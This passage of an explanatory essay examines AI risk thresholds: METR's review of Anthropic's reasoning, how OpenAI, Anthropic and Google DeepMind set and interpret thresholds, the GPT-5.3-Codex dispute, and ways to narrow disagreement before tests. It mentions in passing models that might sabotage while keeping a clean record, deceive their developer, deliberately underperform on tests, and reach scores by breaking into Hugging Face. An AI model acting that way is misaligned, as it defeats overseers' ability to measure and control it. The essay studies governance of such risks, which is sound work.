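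METR agreed that the risk was very low, so it had no rebutting defeater. But METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating any important field after months of public use. An outsider who saw only the two conclusions would have thought that METR found Anthropic's case convincing.

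A clean record is good evidence of safety only if the problem would probably have shown up by now. If Opus 4.6 could automate a whole field of research, some of its many users would probably have noticed within months. But a rare fault can stay hidden for decades, which is why relying on a clean record was a mistake with the Nimrod. A model waiting for a good opportunity to cause harm might also leave a clean record. METR's argument is therefore much stronger for research ability than for sabotage, where it also counted the lack of major incidents in the model's favour.

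The review led to at least one correction. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 employees believed the model met the threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to fix this and published a second version of its review that accounted for the change.

The arrangement still depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The company could have vetoed publication of the review, although it didn't ask for redactions, and METR wants future agreements to drop the veto. Outside review is also not automatic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request a review but had not done so for the August 2026 risk report, according to thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

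## Setting thresholds before the result is known

METR could review Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 4.6 only after Anthropic had reached its conclusion. At that stage, both sides in a dispute know the result and which interpretation of it suits them. A developer and a regulator can prevent some disputes by agreeing before the test what each possible result will lead to.

### Scores, capabilities and expected harm

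A threshold can apply to a model's test score, to what the model can do, or to the harm people expect from releasing it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds of the three leading American developers and proposes common ones. The examples below all appear in that paper, but OpenAI wrote the second and Google DeepMind wrote the third.

| Threshold on | Example | What readers can still dispute after the test |
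|---|---|---|
| A test score | The model completes AISI's cyber range The Last Ones at least once | Whether that score is the right place for the line |
| A capability | The model can automate whole cyberattacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | Whether the score shows that the model can do this |
| Expected harm | The model helps with cyberattacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | What the model can do, who would use it, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do |

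A score threshold set in advance leaves developers and regulators little to argue about once the result is known, because anyone can see whether the score crosses it. They have to argue about what scores mean earlier, when they choose the threshold. That is a better time because neither side yet knows which threshold would favour it, although a developer may have a good guess.

A harm threshold is closest to what people care about, but it gives almost no guidance on how to interpret a test result. The parties also have to define severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Two readers using different definitions could agree on every probability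 and still disagree about whether a model exceeds the threshold.

### Who sets the line and who decides that a model has crossed it

OpenAI uses two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them even during development. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework is based on expected harm, so a model could reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's April 2026 policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and none for cyberattacks.

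In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to cross. A company can still be cautious without a threshold, as Anthropic was when it released Mythos 5 only to trusted organisations, but outsiders could not have predicted that decision from its policy.

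All three companies judge for themselves whether their models have crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and often left it unclear who had the final say. The scores cover only what companies promised to do, and some of the frameworks have changed since.

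A developer can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories must send the AI Office a framework with measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached, and allow a safety margin. They choose the tiers themselves, but the AI Office can challenge their judgement afterwards under powers it gained in August 2026.

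California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. It applies to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to Fortune (2026). A California Assembly committee amended the bill so that these frameworks had to include capability thresholds, but the law lets each company choose its own. The state's Attorney General can therefore seek up to $1 million per violation when a company ignores its threshold, but can't penalize a company for setting it too high.

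In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets both sets of rules. Under this framework, staff set in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a new tier, but the final decision is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI therefore uses the score threshold to determine when to investigate further, and people decide what the result means after seeing it.

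### Results that neither show nor rule out a crossing

Anthropic's April 2026 policy calls for a compelling argument that a model does not significantly raise the chance of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. It does not list the results that would show a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic makes the decision about whether a model has crossed one in the system card, the report it publishes with each model.

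The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, also from April, shows how hard that decision had become. Anthropic wrote of its lower biological threshold that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold", and kept the safeguards on, as it had done with ASL-3 for Opus 4. The upper threshold concerns significant help to people trying to make novel weapons. Anthropic wrote that, on a very literal reading, Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave such help. But it argued that this reading did not match the risks its policy was meant to address, concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording.

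Anthropic was unusually open about this, and it may well have been right about the danger. But it judged the model against what it had meant rather than what it had written. An outsider can check a model against a text, even a badly drafted one, but has to rely on the company's own account of what it meant.

OpenAI has a clearer rule for doubtful results. If it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it. The rule appears in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the August announcement that Astra might be Critical. A rule like this gives a developer a reason to improve its tests, because a vague result leads to restrictions. If a developer had to act only on proof of danger, it would benefit from vague results.

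The rule determines which way OpenAI should lean when in doubt, but somebody still has to judge whether doubt remains. In July, after the Hugging Face incident, two critics of the company, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that an internal OpenAI model already seemed to meet the definition of Critical. OpenAI reached its own view of Astra, a different model, two weeks later.

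OpenAI also had no Critical safeguards ready. Its framework only required it to halt further development until it had specified some. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, kept its largest planned training run of a similar kind on hold, and began rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still used the two levels in November.

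### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A threshold can also fail because people disagree about what should happen once a model has crossed it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, covers a programming model that was the first OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The model had passed all three of OpenAI's main cyber tests, but the system card describes passing them as "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so OpenAI could neither confirm nor rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

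Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and so might have broken SB 53, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The framework requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in cybersecurity. These are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging its work. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

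OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. OpenAI had already explained this in a system card note, where it said it had "recently realized" that the wording was unclear.

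The framework gives each side some support. The column describing the risk at the High threshold includes the words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but the column listing the required safeguards contains no such condition. OpenAI's reading helps explain why the safeguards exist, while the Midas Project's is closer to what the table requires. Calvin, whose organisation had helped to sponsor SB 53, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

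Even on OpenAI's reading, the two sides disagreed about whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and expert judgement. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show the model lacked it, since a less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work. The system card contains evidence for both views. CAISI saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, but the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in one of Irregular's tests.

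OpenAI also treated uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It classed the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because substitute tests had not shown any. If OpenAI had applied the cybersecurity rule to autonomy too, the model would probably have needed the extra safeguards. By OpenAI's own account, its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate, because it checked the model's actions only afterwards.

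This does not prove that OpenAI broke the law. The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating, and a court might accept OpenAI's account of what it meant. But OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by writing down, before it tested the model, whether the safeguards depended on autonomy and what to do if it couldn't measure autonomy. The Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rules before the release.

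### An attempt at common thresholds

Anterola and colleagues want a minimum threshold that outsiders can check and every company can adopt, while leaving companies free to be stricter. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start from expected harm:

expected harm per year = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They calculate this for each kind of attack with and without AI, add up the differences, and multiply the total by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access, less than 1 for access limited to vetted users, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download the model.

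They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year, and they compare this with the $1 billion in SB 53. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to below about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

The calculation shows which facts a developer and a regulator would need to agree on, but it can't yet settle a dispute. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves, including the effect of each kind of release. About 73% of the harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, and they assume that AI does nothing to help defenders. The $1 billion in SB 53 also refers to a single incident, not a year's total. They are most confident that the harm from public access would exceed $1 billion, because it does so even when they cut their estimate of existing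 cybercrime from $500 billion a year to $100 billion, but that check doesn't vary their assumptions about how much AI adds.

They therefore propose a cyber threshold that does not depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to add safeguards once the confidence interval for a model's rate of completing The Last Ones was entirely above zero, with 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) for each run. The interval is meant to keep one lucky run from deciding the result, but with the kind they chose, a single success is enough to put the lower end above zero. A model that succeeds in 5% of runs would cross the threshold in 40% of ten-run tests (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 92% of fifty-run tests.

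Fixing the number of runs in advance, as they recommend, at least prevents anyone from choosing it to suit the result. Requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to be above 5% would also stop a single success in ten runs from counting. Mythos Preview's six successes in ten would still count, because the lower end is about 26%, but GPT-5.5's two in ten would not, because the lower end is about 3%.

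For biology, Anterola and colleagues could not set a threshold. They found no test that meets all three of their criteria: it covers the whole path to an attack, other groups have validated it, and models have not already saturated it. They also had almost no record of sophisticated biological attacks to check an estimate against. Instead, they described a possible threshold, which would be met if experts estimated that AI roughly doubles the chance of a successful attack by helping with the physical and hands-on stages. Nobody has yet collected those estimates in a form that all the companies could use.

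Their third threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, is based on the rate of progress on benchmarks. Anthropic's threshold is twice the normal rate, which Anterola and colleagues take as an average over a year. One of OpenAI's is five times the normal rate for several months. They treat the two as equivalent because a year at twice the normal rate and three months at five times the normal rate (4 × 3 = 12) both add 12 months of progress. They adopt OpenAI's threshold as the common minimum. By their calculation, Anthropic's models improved at 2.66 times the normal rate between November 2025 and April 2026, so Mythos Preview did not cross that threshold.

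But the two thresholds are equivalent only in that case. A company that improved at 2.66 times the normal rate for a year would pass Anthropic's threshold but never reach the common one. A minimum that every company can accept may therefore miss a change that one of them already considers serious.

No official body can yet enforce such a shared threshold, and companies might support one for mixed reasons. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to go further than that law. An expert told Fortune that this might help prevent a catastrophe and might also hinder OpenAI's competitors.

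### Finding the disputed band

Before a test, a developer and a regulator can work out which results would divide them. Consider again the two who both rated a model's danger at 45, would restrict it above 50, and gave the score the same weight as their earlier estimate. Each subtracts the test's bias, as they see it, from the score and averages the result with 45. A reader therefore restricts the model if:

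(45 + score − bias) ÷ 2 > 50

which means:

score > 55 + bias

The developer thinks the test overstates danger by 25 points, so its cut-off is 80. The regulator thinks the test understates danger by 10 points, so its cut-off is 45. Both would release a model that scored 30 and restrict one that scored 90, even though they disagree about the test. They would reach different decisions only for a model that scored between 45 and 80.

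The two cut-offs are 35 points apart because the developer and the regulator disagree by 35 points about the bias. A more precise test wouldn't narrow that gap. If it led both to give the score 80% of the weight, the cut-offs would fall to 76.25 and 41.25, still 35 points apart.

A calibration study can narrow the gap between the developer and the regulator. Testers could run the evaluation on several older models whose danger other researchers have measured more directly, for example in laboratory trials. If the study convinced both sides that the test overstates danger by 0 to 10 points, the developer would then choose 10 and the regulator 0, the figures closest to their old opinions.

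| | Developer's cut-off | Regulator's cut-off | Width of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the study | 80 | 45 | 35 |
| After the study | 65 | 55 | 10 |

They would still disagree about the model that scored 60, but they would now agree to release one that scored 50 and to restrict one that scored 70. Before, they would have disagreed about both.

The study is most useful if it is done before anyone knows the score. Once both sides have seen a score of 60, they can calculate that the developer wins if the bias is more than 5 points and the regulator wins if it is less. Each side then has a reason to dispute a result that favors the other.

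The cut-offs also depend on the other causes of disagreement. The regulator's cut-off would have been five points lower if it had started at 50 instead of 45, and ten points lower if it had wanted to restrict models above 45 instead of 50. The two sides can find out how wide the band is by exchanging cut-offs, but they also need to exchange their assumptions to find out why.

### Agreeing on what happens inside the band

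The two sides can agree in advance on what to do if a score falls within the remaining ten points, which they can't remove by arguing about the bias.

The developer and the regulator can arrange a further test of the assumption they disagree about. They should decide in advance who runs it, how long it can take and which results would support each side. Otherwise they may just argue about the second test instead.

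Interim safeguards can work even if neither side changes its mind, because people should accept a less burdensome precaution at a lower probability of danger. Suppose both sides would limit access to vetted customers for any model they rated above 45, and keep the full restriction for models above 50. Each side adds the bias it assumes to 45, so the cut-off score for limited access is 55 for the developer and 45 for the regulator. Both would therefore accept limited access for every score between 55 and 65, which is the whole range still in dispute.

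This creates a new band from 45 to 55, where the regulator wants release only to vetted customers and the developer wants full release. But a mistake there matters less, because the choice is only between those two options.

The parties can also name an outside reviewer to rule only on scores between 55 and 65. Both may accept this more easily because the reviewer would have much less power than one who could overrule either side on anything. The reviewer should not depend on either side for money or future access. OpenAI's advisory group can't fill this role because its members work for the company, whose leaders can reject the group's advice.

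These options work best together. For example, a developer and a regulator could agree to release a model in the band only to vetted customers for 60 days while an outside team runs a specified test. If the test is inconclusive, the reviewer would decide. They also need a rule for what happens if nobody decides in time. The regulator has little reason to hurry if the limits continue after the deadline, and the developer gains by delaying if they lapse.

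### How bank regulators dealt with the same problem

Bank regulators have long let large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans and trades are. A bank that estimates less risk can hold less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, so it has an incentive to use optimistic models.

In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, published the results of an experiment in which it gave 15 banks the same hypothetical portfolios of trades and asked how much capital each portfolio would require. For the most diversified portfolio, the answers ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. Differences in the banks' own assets can't explain this range, because they all assessed the same trades. Some of the variation arose because national supervisors had imposed different requirements on the banks' models.

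A second study that year asked 32 banks about borrowers they had in common. Their answers differed enough to move a reported capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as two percentage points, though for most banks the shift was one point or less. The Committee also found that much of the overall variation in banks' risk figures reflected real differences in what they owned, so not all disagreement between models was a problem.

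In 2017 the Committee agreed to stop banks from using their own models to bring their total risk figure below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. If the formula gives 100, a bank whose models give 50 has to use 72.5, while a bank whose models give 80 can use 80.

AI evaluators could copy both steps. They could give several developers, auditors and agencies the same test transcripts from an imaginary model and ask each to estimate the probability that the model is dangerous. Everyone would have the same evidence, so large differences between their estimates would have to come from priors, likelihood models or interests. Regulators could then limit how far a developer may discount an alarming score. If the developer in the example could subtract no more than 10 points, its cut-off would fall from 80 to 65 even without a calibration study, and the disputed band would shrink from 35 points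 to 20.

If the developer was right that the test overstated danger by 25 points, the limit would wrongly restrict harmless models that scored between 65 and 80. Banks with unusually safe assets make a similar complaint about the floor. Bank regulators can at least compare banks' estimates with records of which borrowers failed to repay. AI regulators have far fewer outcomes to learn from, and no standard formula that both sides accept.

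### Gaming, outdated tests and rigid rules

A developer that knows the threshold can aim to stay just below it. It could train a model to do badly on the kind of task tested, or stop trying to elicit better performance once the score is close to the threshold. Even an honest developer may get a misleading result from a fixed token budget. Anterola and colleagues note that success on The Last Ones keeps rising as models get more tokens, so a model that fails every run at 100 million tokens might succeed with more, and an attacker can use more. They also warn that a company could delay a release to keep its measured rate of progress below the threshold.

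Outsiders can make a test harder to game by choosing its questions from a large pool after the developer has finished the model. Keeping the whole test secret, as the NSA does with its classified benchmark, protects it better but prevents others from checking the result.

Tests also go out of date quickly. Anterola and colleagues' paper, published on 20 July 2026, listed The Last Ones as a test that models had not yet saturated, and the best average in its table was 22 of 32 steps. AISI and CAISI reported that same month that the most capable American models averaged 28.5. A threshold of one completed run is already too low to distinguish between the leading models. Anterola and colleagues propose higher levels for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into well-defended networks, but developers and regulators would have to agree on the details before models reached those levels.

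A fixed rule can also give the wrong answer in cases nobody foresaw. If OpenAI had decided by score alone in July 2026, it would have had to accept results that its models obtained partly by breaking into Hugging Face. The parties can list in advance the reasons for setting a score aside, such as leaked answers, a faulty test environment or signs that the model held back. Those reasons should apply to high and low scores alike, so that a developer can't investigate only the results it dislikes.

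Companies will need to revise their thresholds, but revisions can weaken them. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had made their commitments weaker or less specific without clear justification. SB 53 allows a company to change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a company could relax a rule shortly before releasing a model that would have broken it. A stricter rule would apply each change only to models that the company has not yet tested. OpenAI could then have corrected its wording in February 2026 for later models, but would still have had to defend its treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex under the old text.
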